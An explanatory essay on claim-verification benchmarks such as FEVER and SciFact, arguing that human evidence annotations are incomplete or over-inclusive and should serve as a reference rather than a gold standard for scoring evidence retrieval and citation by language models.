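# Why human evidence annotations are a reference, not a gold standard, for evaluating how language models retrieve evidence

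## How claim-verification benchmarks use evidence chosen by people

In claim verification, a system checks a claim, usually a single sentence, against a body of text such as Wikipedia or a collection of scientific papers. It returns a verdict (supported, refuted or not enough information) and the evidence that justifies it. Researchers compare systems on benchmarks, which are fixed collections of claims for which people have already recorded a verdict and marked the evidence.

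One widely used benchmark is FEVER (Fact Extraction and VERification), which Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues (2018) built from Wikipedia. One of its claims places the Rodney King riots in the most populous county of the United States. A sentence on the riots' page places them in Los Angeles County, and a sentence on the county's page describes it as the country's most populous. Neither sentence settles the claim alone. Each is an *evidence piece*, the smallest unit that a person or a system can select (in some benchmarks, a table cell or a snippet). The two form an *evidence group*, a set of pieces that together settle the claim. About 17 percent of FEVER's claims need more than one sentence, and some claims have several groups, each sufficient on its own.

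Language models now do much the same task. *An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs* (2026) gave each of three small open models a claim and the five sentences that a search component had ranked highest. Their instructions were to use only those sentences and to answer "Support", "Contradict" or "Not Enough Evidence".

A correct verdict is weak proof that a model had good evidence, because a strong model often knows the answer already. *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (2026) reports a small experiment in which Claude Opus 4.8 judged 63 claims from AVeriTeC, a benchmark of real-world claims. The model's accuracy was 81.0 percent with no evidence and 87.3 percent with the evidence recorded in the benchmark, a difference of four claims. With sentences from a simple word-matching search, its accuracy fell to 38.1 percent. Evaluating the evidence therefore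 requires scoring it directly, which in turn requires reference evidence to compare it with. The paper uses the field's standard terms, "gold" and "oracle", for the benchmark's own evidence.

### Retrieving candidates and selecting among them

*Minimal Evidence Group Identification for Claim Verification* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) divides the work into three steps. Evidence retrieval coarsely filters thousands of candidates, evidence selection closely examines the remaining ones and picks the pieces that bear on the claim, and stance prediction produces the verdict. Retrieval and selection are different problems, although people often call the two together "retrieval", as do some benchmark tables. Retrieval fails when it misses the right page, but even when it finds that page, selection can still pick the wrong sentences or too many of them.

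Benchmarks use human annotations mostly to score how well systems select evidence sentences. FEVER's annotators marked sentences, so a retrieved page counts as correct only if it contains a marked sentence. *A Review on Fact Extraction and Verification* (2020) lists the usual measures for sentence selection as precision (the share of returned sentences that annotators had marked), recall (the share of the annotators' evidence that the system returned) and F1, which combines the two. FEVER's main score requires both a correct verdict and at least one complete group of annotated sentences. According to the same review, most studies from 2019 and 2020 reused an existing document search method and focused on selecting sentences and predicting verdicts.

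By that stage, the pool of candidate sentences is small. Alt, Hirsch and colleagues (2026) assembled a test set from three older benchmarks in *User-Centric Evidence Ranking for Attribution and Fact Verification*. Its claims from FEVER have an average of 12.8 candidate sentences each, and those from WiCE, a benchmark that checks Wikipedia statements against web pages, have 41.8. A person could read the candidates for a typical claim from either benchmark in a few minutes. One might therefore expect people to be able to produce a near-perfect answer key for this step, even if nobody could do so for the whole of Wikipedia.

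### How FEVER's annotators worked

FEVER contains 185,445 claims. Annotators wrote them by extracting facts from Wikipedia sentences and then altering many of them, for instance by negating them or swapping one entity for another. In a separate step, annotators labelled each claim, knowing which page it came from but not which sentence.

The labelling screen showed the introduction of the Wikipedia page on the claim's main entity, split into sentences, along with the introductions of the pages linked from it. Annotators could add the introduction of any other Wikipedia page by pasting in its address, but they could not select evidence from the body of any article.

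Annotators were told, roughly, to read down the page until they found a relevant sentence. If it settled the claim alone, they were to press "Supports" or "Refutes" and keep reading. If it settled only part of the claim, they were to tick sentences from the linked pages that supplied "the minimal amount of supporting information needed", record the combination, and keep reading. They were to submit at the end of the page. Annotators who found nothing chose "not enough information".

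To keep annotators consistent, the guidelines told them to ask themselves a question that began "If I was given only the selected sentences". It asked whether they would then have strong reason to believe the claim was true, or stronger reason to believe it was false. Annotators who were still uncertain had to ask what further information the selection needed. *Evidence-based verification and correction of textual claims*, Thorne's doctoral thesis (2022), describes the standard of proof as that of a reasonable average person. Annotators had no hard time limit but were advised to spend no more than 2 to 3 minutes per claim.

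This is a sensible way to label a very large number of claims, but some valid evidence will go unmarked even when the annotator does everything right. Annotators had only a few minutes. The instructions asked for more than one group of evidence where the page offered more than one, but they also told annotators to tick only the first of several equally relevant entries, such as the films in an actor's filmography.

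The question about further information instead encourages annotators to add sentences until they have no doubt left. Doubt varies from person to person, so annotators will disagree about which background sentences are necessary. Thorne calls the sufficiency of evidence one of the main difficulties in designing the task, since annotators brought different background knowledge to it. The guidelines therefore asked them to err on the side of caution about what counts as common knowledge, and to use linked pages for facts that an average person may not know.

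### The argument of Li and colleagues

Li and colleagues wanted something stricter than most benchmarks ask for. Given a claim and a list of candidates, their system should return a *minimal evidence group*: one that fully supports the claim, contains nothing redundant and is as small as possible. They tested it on groups that annotators had marked in WiCE and in SciFact, a benchmark of biomedical claims. In the paper's limitations section they then explain why the results need careful reading. As numbered steps, the argument goes:

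1. Annotators are good at proposing salient evidence groups, but they usually do not find every valid one.
2. Annotators tend to select more pieces than the claim needs, because the extra ones give context. A group with surplus pieces is no longer non-redundant or minimal.
3. The annotations should therefore "only be treated as a reference, instead of an absolute gold standard".
4. A score against the annotations therefore measures a system's agreement with the annotators, and does not necessarily measure whether its evidence groups are correct.

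An example from FEVER's guidelines illustrates the first two steps. The claim is that George Washington was a soldier, born in 1732. The opening sentence of his page is enough to support this, because it calls him a soldier and gives his dates. A later sentence about his command of the Continental Army, combined with another that gives his birth date, also supports it. If an annotator marks only the opening sentence, a system that returns the other two has found a valid group but is scored as wrong. If the annotator also marks the sentence about the army for context, a system that returns only the opening sentence misses half of the marked evidence, even though the claim needs nothing more.

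Either premise alone would be enough to get to step 3. Missing evidence groups make valid alternatives look like errors, while surplus pieces make answers that leave out unneeded evidence look incomplete. The conclusion in step 4 is weaker than it may sound, because "not necessarily" means that scores could still track correctness quite well.

Li and colleagues also note that, unless a dataset's documentation is explicit, nobody can tell whether the sentences marked as evidence fully support the claim or are merely relevant to it.

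The argument applies first to the paper's own results. In their tests, Li and colleagues assumed that every annotated group fully supports its claim, that every such group is minimal, and that no unmarked sentence supports the claim at all. They write in the limitations section that these assumptions are hard to verify. On WiCE, their method's top prediction exactly matched an annotated group 64.0 percent of the time, compared with 45.6 percent when they asked the language model for a minimal group. If the argument is right, the remaining 36 percent includes both wrong answers and correct ones that no annotator recorded, in unknown proportions.

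All of this comes from the 2024 preprint. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) published a version under the same title at a May workshop on trustworthy language processing. Its abstract reports the same gains over direct prompting (18.4 and 34.8 percentage points on the two datasets) and is otherwise little changed. It replaces "claim verification" with "fact verification" in one place, and refers to a "Set Cover-like" problem instead of Set Cover, the classic problem of covering a list of items with as few sets as possible. Neither abstract mentions the reliability of annotations. The paper is about a method and makes the argument only as a caveat, without a study of annotators to support it.

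Li and colleagues report observing, in four earlier datasets including FEVER and SciFact, that people can find one plausible minimal group of evidence but struggle to find them all, and that different annotators propose different groups. They add that some marked groups in WiCE contain another marked group for the same claim plus extra sentences, which is what we would expect if annotators selected too much. They give no counts for these observations, so we don't know how many claims have a valid group that nobody marked, or how many marked groups contain a sentence they could lose. The distinction between a reference and a gold standard matters a great deal if both proportions are one in three, but hardly matters in practice if they are one in a hundred.

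Other researchers who know these datasets disagree about whether the annotated evidence is complete. FEVER's creators support the first premise. In *The Fact Extraction and VERification (FEVER) Shared Task*, Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues (2018) wrote that the annotators' evidence was often incomplete, which they attributed to a trade-off between speed and coverage. Yet Alt and colleagues inspected random samples from FEVER, WiCE and a third benchmark, HoVer, and report that the annotated groups were sufficient, exhaustive and minimal. If that description is accurate, the argument's two premises cannot both be true of these datasets, so they need to be tested against measurements.

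### Why the scores matter outside the benchmarks

Developers now often instruct language models to cite evidence for their answers. Alt and colleagues point out that users are then expected to read the cited text and confirm that it supports what the model wrote. Selecting this evidence is the same step as in claim verification, except that the claim is the model's own sentence.

Language models often cite sources poorly. Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* compared eight AI search engines and found all of them bad at citing news. *CiteVQA* (2026), a benchmark that requires models to cite the exact region of a document that supports each answer, tested 20 models that read text and images. Even the top models sometimes answered correctly but cited an entirely wrong location. Few users will check every citation, so most have to rely on other people's measurements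 of citation quality.

Any flaws in the annotated evidence also affect those measurements. *ProvenAI* (2026) scores a model's citations by precision, recall and F1 against the "gold supporting titles" that come with a dataset of questions. A cited document counts as a match if its title shares enough words with a title on the list. Citing a document that supports the answer equally well but has a title that doesn't match lowers the model's precision. A model with a high citation score may therefore be the one that cites the best evidence, or the one that chooses documents most like the people who built the list did.

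Human selections also shape newer benchmarks that try to do without them. *ResearchQA* (2026) bases its design on QASPER, a set of questions about research papers with hand-extracted evidence, and examines whether a strong language model plus a mechanical check against the source text could replace the annotators. *CiteVQA* avoids manual annotation as too expensive and too inconsistent. For long research reports, which have no list of correct citations, a language model can act as the judge, but someone then has to check its judgments. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) compared an automatic judge with 15 researchers, who assessed 80 claims from such reports along with their citations. The researchers agreed with the judge 69 percent of the time on whether the sources fully supported a claim, and 75 percent of the time on whether an individual citation supported it.

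## Sufficiency, non-redundancy and minimality

To say that annotators miss evidence, or mark too much of it, we need to define how much evidence is exactly enough. Li and colleagues base their definition on entailment. Given a claim *c* and a list of candidate pieces of evidence *E* = {e1, e2, ...}, they consider any set *S* of pieces from *E*. *S* fully supports *c* if its pieces together entail all of the claim, and partially supports *c* if they entail only part of it. Entailment here is looser than logical proof. Evidence entails a claim if a person who accepts the evidence would conclude that the claim is true.

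In these terms:

- *S* is sufficient if it fully supports *c*.
- *S* is non-redundant if it is sufficient and removing any one piece leaves a set that no longer fully supports *c*.
- *S* is minimal if it is sufficient and no other sufficient set from *E* has fewer pieces.

A minimal evidence group is sufficient, non-redundant and minimal. Minimality implies non-redundancy, because a group with an unnecessary piece would contain a smaller sufficient group. Li and colleagues list non-redundancy separately, perhaps because they think of it as a relation between pieces, which should not be "redundant with each other".

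They also write that *S* does not support *c* if none of its pieces entails *c*. Taken literally, this would rule out most groups of two or more pieces, because the pieces in those groups entail the claim only together. They presumably mean that no piece entails any part of *c*.

Their example is a claim about an unreleased song by the Canadian band the Tragically Hip, which the radio station K-Rock played in October 2018. Three pieces of candidate evidence, e1, e2 and e3, each support the claim, but none is sufficient alone. The pairs {e1, e2} and {e2, e3} are both sufficient, while e1 and e3 repeat each other. All three together are also sufficient, but either e1 or e3 can be removed. Both pairs are minimal, so a claim can have several minimal groups of evidence, and those groups can overlap.

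The evidence comes from a web page by K-Rock 105.7. If the labels follow the order of the page, e1 is its title. In e2, the station writes that it played a song from a special package on Wednesday, October 17, 2018, and in e3 that it played "Wait So Long" a couple of times "on the 17th". The full date would then come from e2, and the song's name from either e3 or (presumably) the title. A later sentence mentions that the song is on the band's official list of 61 unreleased songs, but Li and colleagues do not include that sentence among the supporting pieces. A strict reader might, since neither e2 nor e3 establishes that the song was unreleased. Two careful people could therefore disagree about what is sufficient, even in an example chosen for its clarity.

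### Non-redundant does not mean smallest

Suppose that one piece of evidence, a, settles a claim alone, while b and d settle it only together. The set {b, d} is non-redundant, because neither b nor d is enough without the other, but it is not minimal, because {a} is smaller. The George Washington claim from FEVER's guidelines has this structure, with the opening sentence as a and the two later ones as b and d. The pair is good evidence, but a search for the smallest group should reject it.

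Li and colleagues use "minimal" to mean smallest. Mathematicians usually call a set minimum if no other is smaller and minimal if every element is needed, so they would call {b, d} minimal.

The difference matters in practice because non-redundancy takes much less computation to achieve than minimality. *MiniVer-V* (Chen, Kong and Cai, 2026) verifies claims about short videos, using transcript segments, frame descriptions and web search results as evidence. Its greedy method starts from a pool of at most ten pieces, ranked by relevance, and adds them one at a time until a language model judges the selection sufficient with a confidence of at least 0.8. It then tries removing each selected piece in turn, and discards it if the remaining pieces are still sufficient. This takes at most about twenty judgments, whereas a pool of ten has 1,023 non-empty subsets. Pruning reduced the average selection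 from 5.4 pieces to 4.1, with no significant change in the quality of the verdicts.

Chen and colleagues point out that removing any single piece from the final set would make it insufficient, but that a smaller sufficient set may exist. If b and d rank above a, the method adds those two, finds them sufficient and stops before it reaches a. Pruning then removes neither. Starting with all three pieces would not solve the problem, because the result depends on which piece the method tries to remove first. Trying a first leaves {b, d}, while trying b first leaves {a}.

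### How SciFact defines a rationale

Li and colleagues call SciFact the only existing dataset whose annotation instructions match all three properties. Evidence groups in SciFact are called rationales. In *Fact or Fiction*, Wadden, Lin and colleagues (2020) define a rationale as a minimal collection of sentences from a paper's abstract that a domain expert could reasonably judge to imply the claim. The expert treats the sentences together as premises and reads them in the context of the abstract.

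That leaves the meaning of "minimal" open, but the annotators' instructions settle it. Wadden's *Evidence annotation guide* asks annotators to remove a sentence whenever the remaining ones are sufficient without it, which is the test for non-redundancy. It also gives an invented claim, that aspirin reduces headaches in people genetically predisposed to migraines. One sentence restates the claim almost word for word. Two others support it jointly, one describing a trial of aspirin in people prone to migraines and the other reporting that the intervention cut headache frequency by half. Wadden wants annotators to record both sets, "not just the obvious re-phrases". But the second set, like {b, d}, uses two sentences where one is sufficient, so SciFact's instructions match sufficiency and non-redundancy but contradict minimality.

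The mismatch affects at most 103 of the 1,645 rationales in SciFact, about 6 percent. The other 1,542 are each a single sentence, so they cannot fail the test of minimality.

SciFact also restricts overlap between rationales, which the definitions of Li and colleagues do not. Many abstracts contain more than one rationale for the same claim (443 of the 995 pairs of claim and abstract with evidence), but Wadden and colleagues report that these are mutually exclusive, so no sentence belongs to two of them. In the guide, Wadden lets annotators reuse a sentence that only supplies context, but not one that states a finding. The two K-Rock groups share e2, so a dataset whose groups never overlap could not include both, however diligent its annotators were.

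### Searching for the smallest group

The search method of Li and colleagues works upwards from single pieces:

1. A language model labels each piece as full support, partial support or no support for the claim.
2. If any piece fully supports the claim, the search returns every such piece and stops.
3. Otherwise, it drops the pieces with no support and merges the partly supporting ones into pairs. A separate prompt first asks the model whether the two pieces are redundant, and the search skips the pair if the answer is yes.
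4. The model labels each remaining pair. If any pair fully supports the claim, the search returns all the pairs that do and stops.
5. If none does, the search merges the partly supporting sets into sets of three, and continues in this way up to a preset maximum size.

On the K-Rock claim, the first round should label e1, e2 and e3 as partial support. The redundancy check then rules out {e1, e3}, and the second round finds both valid pairs. If a claim's valid groups are {a} and {b, d}, the search returns {a} in the first round and never checks {b, d}. Even with perfect judgments, it finds all valid groups of the smallest size but can miss larger ones. In their experiments, Li and colleagues kept only the group that the model scored highest for full support.

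Checking every possible set would be expensive. A claim with 42 candidates, about the average for WiCE, has 861 possible pairs and 11,480 possible sets of three. Li and colleagues derive three principles for skipping most of them:

1. Any superset of a minimal group fully supports the claim.
2. Any smaller, non-empty part of a minimal group partially supports the claim.
3. A set that fully supports the claim, or does not support it at all, is never part of a larger minimal group.

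The third principle, which follows from the second, is the most useful because it lets the search limit merging to sets with partial support.

However, the second principle assumes that each piece supports part of the claim by itself, and some evidence supports a claim only as a chain. In the Rodney King example, the sentence about the county's population has nothing to do with riots when taken alone. If the model labels it as no support, the search drops it in the first round and can never form the correct pair. If the model labels it as partial support, the search works. The prompt describes partial support as covering part of the claim but needing other evidence to complete it, so a model could give the sentence either label.

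The redundancy check can also block a valid group. It tests whether two pieces "are talking about the same thing" and whether one is unnecessary. Two sentences about the same broadcast may each contain a detail needed to assess the claim, but if the model wrongly labels them redundant, the search never tries that pair.

To shorten the search on WiCE, Li and colleagues also discarded every candidate that shared no word stem with the claim. This removed 55.6 percent of the candidates, but it meant the search could no longer fully recover 6.7 percent of the annotated groups.

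### Why finding the smallest group is hard

Set Cover is the problem of covering a list of items with as few sets as possible. Deciding whether *k* sets are enough is NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves every case in a time that stays manageable as the input grows.

Li and colleagues connect this to evidence by imagining a perfect model that splits the claim into atomic units and identifies which units each evidence piece verifies. Finding a minimal group means choosing the fewest pieces that together verify every unit. Any Set Cover problem can take this form, with the items as units and the sets as evidence pieces, so a fast method for finding minimal groups would also solve Set Cover fast. The ideal version is therefore NP-complete. The real task, which has no perfect model, is at least as hard, so it is NP-hard.

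The ideal version leaves out chains like the one in the Rodney King claim because it assumes that each useful piece of evidence verifies some unit on its own. The proof still holds, since a problem with a hard special case is hard in general.

The two versions of the paper describe the reduction in opposite directions. The preprint reduces Set Cover to the problem of finding minimal groups, as a proof of hardness requires. But Li and colleagues write in the abstract of the published version that the problem "can be reduced to a Set Cover-like problem". That would show only that finding minimal groups is no harder than the Set Cover-like problem, so it could still be easy.

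NP-hardness is also less of an obstacle here than it sounds, because it concerns the worst case and evidence groups tend to be tiny. In WiCE, the smallest annotated group for a claim averages 1.31 sentences, and no rationale in SciFact has more than three. If no group needs to be larger than three, the number of sets to check grows only with the cube of the number of candidates. However, each check requires a call to a language model. Li and colleagues consider the worst-case running time too long for a production system and instead recommend their method for creating datasets, where speed matters less. They also think faster approximate methods would be difficult to develop, because current models have difficulty tracking which parts of a claim the evidence has already covered.

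### What counts as partial support

The search depends on the label "partial support" at every step, but the label has no agreed definition. Li and colleagues note that even WiCE, which proposed the label, did not define it clearly. They treat partial support as anything between full support and none, and found it the hardest label for their model to predict.

SciFact's annotators had rules for judging how fully evidence supports a claim. Wadden counts evidence for a special case of the claim as full support. For example, "Smoking causes lung cancer in men" fully supports "Smoking causes cancer", because people who say the latter rarely mean every form of cancer. Evidence for only a more general version of the claim counts as partial support, so "Smoking causes cancer" partially supports "Smoking causes pancreatic cancer in men". Annotators who chose partial support had to rewrite the claim,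 with as few changes as possible, so that the evidence fully supported it.

These rules are reasonable for labelling, but they don't define partial support in the way the search needs. In the search, a partly supporting piece is an unfinished group that other pieces might complete. A sentence that completed the evidence on pancreatic cancer in men would probably be sufficient alone, which would make the general sentence redundant. The mismatch is clearer with numbers. Wadden counts a figure of 18,102 as partial support for the claim that 20,000 Americans have asthma, and it is hard to see what second sentence could complete that support.

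He counts a figure of 150,000 as contradicting the claim that 20,000 Americans have asthma. He acknowledges that the claim is technically true if 150,000 have it, but that is not its intended meaning. FEVER's annotators followed the opposite rule for awards, counting a person who won five Academy Awards as having won three. So evidence of a larger number can be a sufficient supporting group under one benchmark's rules and a sufficient refuting group under another's. Neither rule follows from the definition of entailment, though each suits its own examples.

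### Refuted claims and conflicting evidence

Li and colleagues consider only whether evidence supports a claim. They leave contradiction for future work and expect their concepts to extend to it with a "minor fix". Two problems suggest that this expectation is optimistic.

Benchmarks disagree about what it takes to refute a claim. Take the claim "Shakira is Canadian" and a sentence that describes her as a Colombian singer. Thorne and colleagues instructed FEVER's annotators to answer "not enough information", because a person can have two citizenships. They wanted more explicit evidence to refute the claim, such as a statement that Canada had denied her citizenship. Aly, Guo and colleagues (2021) considered that verdict forced and unnatural. For *FEVEROUS*, a successor to FEVER with 87,026 claims and evidence from tables as well as text, they told annotators to ask themselves whether they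 would feel misled by the claim, given the evidence they had found. By that standard, the sentence about Shakira refutes the claim.

For the same claim, the same sentence is sufficient evidence by itself in FEVEROUS but doesn't count as an evidence group in FEVER. FEVER's rule is closer to strict entailment, while FEVEROUS's is closer to how people read an encyclopedia, where they expect an article to mention a second nationality. Aly and colleagues accept that the FEVEROUS rule leaves more room for ambiguity, since it depends partly on what an annotator expects a Wikipedia page to contain. It still seems to have worked well in practice, since when two annotators chose identical evidence, their agreement on the verdict was 0.92 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance.

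Refutation also changes the structure of the task, because a claim in FEVEROUS is supported only if evidence verifies every part of it, but evidence against one part is enough to refute it. Refutation therefore doesn't require covering a list of units, so the comparison with Set Cover no longer fits. It can still take several pieces of evidence. For example, refuting FEVER's claim that the actor Colin Firth is a Gemini requires both his birthday (10 September) and the dates of the star sign (21 May to 21 June). Neither piece refutes any part of the claim alone, so it is unclear what "partial refutation" would mean for a search that builds groups from partial evidence. Wadden had not settled this when he wrote SciFact's guide, so he asked annotators to mark any contradiction as full and flag it until he had worked out the rules.

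The other problem is that new evidence can undermine old evidence. In formal logic, adding premises never removes a conclusion, so any superset of a sufficient group is sufficient, which is the first pruning principle. This isn't true of ordinary evidence. Thorne and colleagues found Pakistan's GDP ranked 41st in the world on one Wikipedia page and 42nd on another. A sentence from the first page is sufficient to support the claim that Pakistan ranks 41st, but a reasonable reader who also saw the sentence from the second page would no longer be sure. The larger set is not sufficient, although it contains a minimal group.

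The guarantee of greedy pruning depends on the same principle. The method tests each piece once and keeps it if the remaining pieces are not sufficient without it. If removing another piece can make an insufficient set sufficient, a piece kept early on may be redundant by the end.

Such conflicts seem rare on Wikipedia. Thorne and colleagues examined 961 predictions in which their baseline system had the wrong verdict or the wrong evidence, and found five where it had retrieved evidence that contradicted the annotators' evidence. Some of those were mistaken identity, not real inconsistencies. Conflicting evidence is normal in science. Wadden and colleagues ran their system on the claim that patients with coronavirus had responded well to the antiviral combination lopinavir/ritonavir. It returned one abstract reporting that viral loads had fallen significantly after treatment and another reporting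 that the drugs had failed. SciFact avoids the issue by judging each claim against one abstract at a time.

Li and colleagues state that a minimal group shows only how the evidence relates to the claim, not whether the claim is true. Their search stops once it has found enough support, so someone who reads only the returned group cannot tell whether the remaining candidates contradict the claim.

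## Whether annotators find all the evidence

The first premise of Li and colleagues is that annotators are good at proposing evidence groups but usually do not find every valid one. How much this matters depends on what they leave out. Suppose that for the claim that George Washington was a soldier, born in 1732, an annotator marked only the opening sentence of his page. Three kinds of evidence could then be missing:

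- a duplicate, which is a sentence elsewhere that repeats the same facts
- an alternative group, which settles the claim by another route, such as the two later sentences about Washington's army command and his birth date
- verdict-changing evidence, such as a sentence that gives a different year of birth

Under Li and colleagues' definitions, a duplicate also creates a new evidence group because it can replace the original, but a reader who has seen the original learns nothing from the duplicate. When annotators miss duplicates or alternatives, a correct system can look wrong, but the benchmark's verdict on the claim still holds. That verdict may be wrong if they miss evidence that would change it.

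### Sentences that repeat what annotators marked

To test how complete FEVER's evidence annotations are, Thorne and colleagues gave a random 1 percent of the data (about 1,850 claims) to expert annotators. They told the experts to search all of Wikipedia, with no suggested time limit, for every sentence that could serve as evidence. Measured against what the experts found, the ordinary annotators had a precision of 95.42 percent and a recall of 72.36 percent. Nearly everything they marked was evidence, but they missed more than a quarter of what the experts marked.

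Recall here counts sentences, not claims or evidence groups, so it supports the premise less than it seems to. Thorne and colleagues report that most cases of low recall came from claims such as "Akshay Kumar is an actor". For that claim the expert added 34 sentences, most of them film listings, such as one about his role in the 2000 comedy *Hera Pheri*. One listing is enough to support the claim, and the rest add almost nothing. FEVER's guidelines also required annotators to tick only the first entry in such lists.

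A few claims with many evidence sentences can lower recall a great deal. Suppose annotators find the only evidence sentence for each of 99 claims, but just one of the 35 evidence sentences for another claim. They have found 100 of 134 sentences, which is a recall of 75 percent. If we instead average the recall of each claim, the result is 99 percent. We therefore cannot tell from FEVER's 72 percent recall how many claims have a missing group.

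How much evidence annotators found also depended on how thorough they were. Of the 25 or so people who labelled claims, nine had a recall of 70 percent or less, but only two had a precision of 90 percent or less, so they differed more in how long they kept looking than in whether they could recognise evidence.

The comparison also changed two things at once, because the experts had more time and more pages to search. The experts presumably missed some sentences too, so the true recall could be lower than 72 percent.

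### Other ways to settle a claim

Thorne and colleagues accepted from the start that complete annotation was not feasible, and suggested that people later judge any sentences that systems returned but annotators had not marked. In 2018, 23 teams entered a competition on FEVER's test set, and afterwards volunteers from the teams and three of the organisers began to judge this unmarked evidence. Thorne and colleagues report an interim count of 1,003 annotations on 618 claims. For claims that already had a verdict of supported or refuted, the judges found 308 new sets of evidence, of which 280 were single sentences and 28 contained two or more.

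These 308 sets show that FEVER's annotators missed valid evidence, but not how often. The more systems had failed on a claim, the more likely the organisers were to pick it, and a system failed if its evidence did not include a complete annotated group. If a claim has obvious evidence that nobody marked, many systems will return that evidence and fail. The sample therefore over-represented claims with missing annotations. Some of the judges also came from teams whose systems had returned the evidence, although the competition was over by then.

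Thorne and colleagues also did not separate duplicates from alternative groups. Many of the 280 single sentences could just restate a marked sentence. The 28 larger sets are probably an undercount, because most teams scored each sentence separately against the claim, which tends to miss pairs of sentences that count as evidence only together.

Pooling is a method from search engine research for collections too large for anyone to read. Researchers merge the top results from each of several systems into one pool, have people judge everything in it, and treat everything outside it as irrelevant. Pooling works best when the systems differ from one another, because it cannot find anything that they all miss.

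Wadden, Lo and colleagues (2022), in *SCIFACT-OPEN*, used pooling to extend SciFact from about 5,000 research abstracts to 500,000. They ran four systems on 279 claims and took the 250 claim-abstract pairs that each system scored as most likely to contain evidence, which gave 732 pairs after removing duplicates. Annotators with degrees in biology-related fields found evidence in 251 of them. The original dataset had 209 such pairs for these claims, so pooling more than doubled the known evidence.

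SciFact's original annotators had checked each claim only against the abstracts of the articles cited for it, and the corpus had since grown a hundredfold. Annotators had probably never seen most of the new abstracts, so the result does not mean that they overlooked more than half of the evidence. The result shows how incomplete an annotation becomes when researchers reuse it with a much larger collection than the one it was made for.

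The pool was incomplete too. Wadden and colleagues found that it would have included 171 of the 209 original pairs, or 82 percent. If it caught the same share of all the evidence in the corpus, there are about 516 pairs in total, 56 of them still unknown. That estimate is probably too low, because the systems had been developed on the original SciFact, and their predictions overlapped far less on the added abstracts than on the old ones. Of the 251 new pairs, 154 came from only one of the four systems, so a fifth system would probably have found more.

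The evidence was also unevenly spread, with half of it belonging to 34 of the 279 claims. "Obesity is determined in part by genetic factors" has 19 abstracts with evidence, while pooling found nothing new for a claim about inhibiting one enzyme in mice with a particular tumour mutation. Short, general claims about familiar things have the most evidence, as with Akshay Kumar. Unlike the evidence about Akshay Kumar, though, abstracts about obesity usually report separate studies, so most of them are alternatives rather than duplicates.

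When evidence is plentiful, two people can agree about a claim without having read any of the same documents. Wührl, Menchaca Resendiz and colleagues asked annotators to check medical claims from tweets against PubMed, a database of biomedical articles (*What Makes Medical Claims (Un)Verifiable?*, 2024). In a trial batch of ten claims, two annotators agreed on every verdict, but for the claims both called supported, they used the same article only 29 percent of the time.

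Wührl and colleagues later asked nine students of computational linguistics and ten people with a medical background to check ten claims against articles they chose from PubMed. When two students both judged a claim to be supported, they had chosen at least one article in common 48 percent of the time. For two people in the medical group, the figure was 33 percent. A benchmark built from one person's articles would therefore often omit the article that another person used to reach the same verdict. But ten claims is a very small sample, and PubMed gives people far more to choose from than a short list of sentences does.

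### Why people find the obvious evidence first

Li and colleagues call the evidence groups that annotators do find "salient", a term that fits how these studies worked. FEVER's annotators read down a page, and a Wikipedia article normally opens by stating what its subject is, so the sentence that settles "Akshay Kumar is an actor" is likely to be the first one they read. Reading further takes up some of their two or three minutes and will rarely change the verdict.

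Other instructions encourage people to stop even sooner. Wührl and colleagues had annotators start with the first five search results and return to the survey once they found suitable evidence. Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *VeriTrail*, hired people to check AI-written statements against news articles and told them that their evidence did not need to be exhaustive. If ten quotations made the same point, one was enough. They also recommended using the "Find" function to locate key terms, which finds sentences that share the claim's wording but misses those that support it in other words. A researcher who only wants a reliable verdict doesn't need the other nine quotations, but their absence becomes a problem when someone else treats the one quotation as a complete list of the evidence.

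We should expect annotators to miss alternatives made of several sentences more often than single-sentence ones, because groups are harder to notice. A list of 13 candidates, about the average for the FEVER claims in the benchmark of Alt and colleagues, contains 78 possible pairs. An annotator can judge a sentence that is sufficient on its own as soon as they read it. But to see that a sentence about the population of Los Angeles County is relevant, they have to remember that another sentence placed the Rodney King riots there. Pooling will not fully recover the missing groups if the systems also tend to miss them.

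Haste and boredom cannot fully explain why human annotators miss evidence, because language models leave out evidence in a similar way. *RIGOURATE* (2026), a study of exaggeration in scientific papers, used several models as annotators to select evidence for claims. The models typically agreed on the core evidence, but when several passages were valid, some models returned only a subset.

Which evidence stands out also depends on the reader. In the study by Wührl and colleagues, the medical experts overlapped less in the articles they chose than the students did, although they should have converged if one article stood out to everybody. Wührl and colleagues suggest that the experts were more selective and did not accept the first article that might fit. Both groups overlapped more on claims that they refuted, possibly because journals publish fewer negative results, which left fewer articles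 to choose from.

### Omissions that change the verdict

The verdict "not enough information" is the most likely to be wrong when annotators miss evidence. FEVER's annotators were supposed to use it when no amount of information in Wikipedia could settle the claim, which nobody can establish in three minutes. The re-annotation after the 2018 competition moved 87 claims out of this category, 44 to "supported" and 43 to "refuted". It found only three errors among the sampled claims already labelled "supported" or "refuted".

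Like the 308 new sets of evidence, the 87 are not a base rate. A system fails on a "not enough information" claim by giving a verdict, so the sampling favoured claims on which many systems gave a verdict as if they had found evidence. The contrast between 87 and three still makes sense, because others can check a sentence that an annotator marks as evidence, but an answer of "not enough information" rests only on a search that found nothing.

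*Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026) describes a labelling rule that corrects for missed evidence. Three annotators judge each claim, and if some answer "not enough information" while others answer "supported" or "refuted", the researchers keep the answer that comes with evidence. However, the rule also allows one annotator who misread a source to override two who correctly answered "not enough information".

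Annotators sometimes suspect that they have missed evidence. In the full medical dataset of Wührl and colleagues, 447 of the 1,448 claims were labelled unverifiable because annotators found no evidence after refining their search for up to three minutes. For about a fifth of these claims, the annotators were pretty confident or very confident that evidence existed. Expertise may help annotators find it. Of the ten claims given to both the medical group and the students, most of the medical group found support for two that most of the students had called unverifiable.

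Even with more time, annotators may not find all the evidence when they search the whole web. The annotators for *BrowseComp-Plus* (2025), a question-answering benchmark, checked documents that OpenAI's o3 model had gathered for 1,005 pairs of questions and answers. If the documents were not sufficient, they had to search for at least 20 minutes before giving up. Only 830 pairs passed, and the others failed most often because the annotators could not find enough additional evidence.

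Sometimes the decisive evidence is not in the material that annotators receive. Metropolitansky and Larson used 560 claims from AI-written answers to questions about the news. Four hired annotators saw the nine or ten articles linked to each claim, while one of the researchers could search all 1,479 articles. For 13 percent of the claims, the linked articles were not enough to determine whether the claim was supported.

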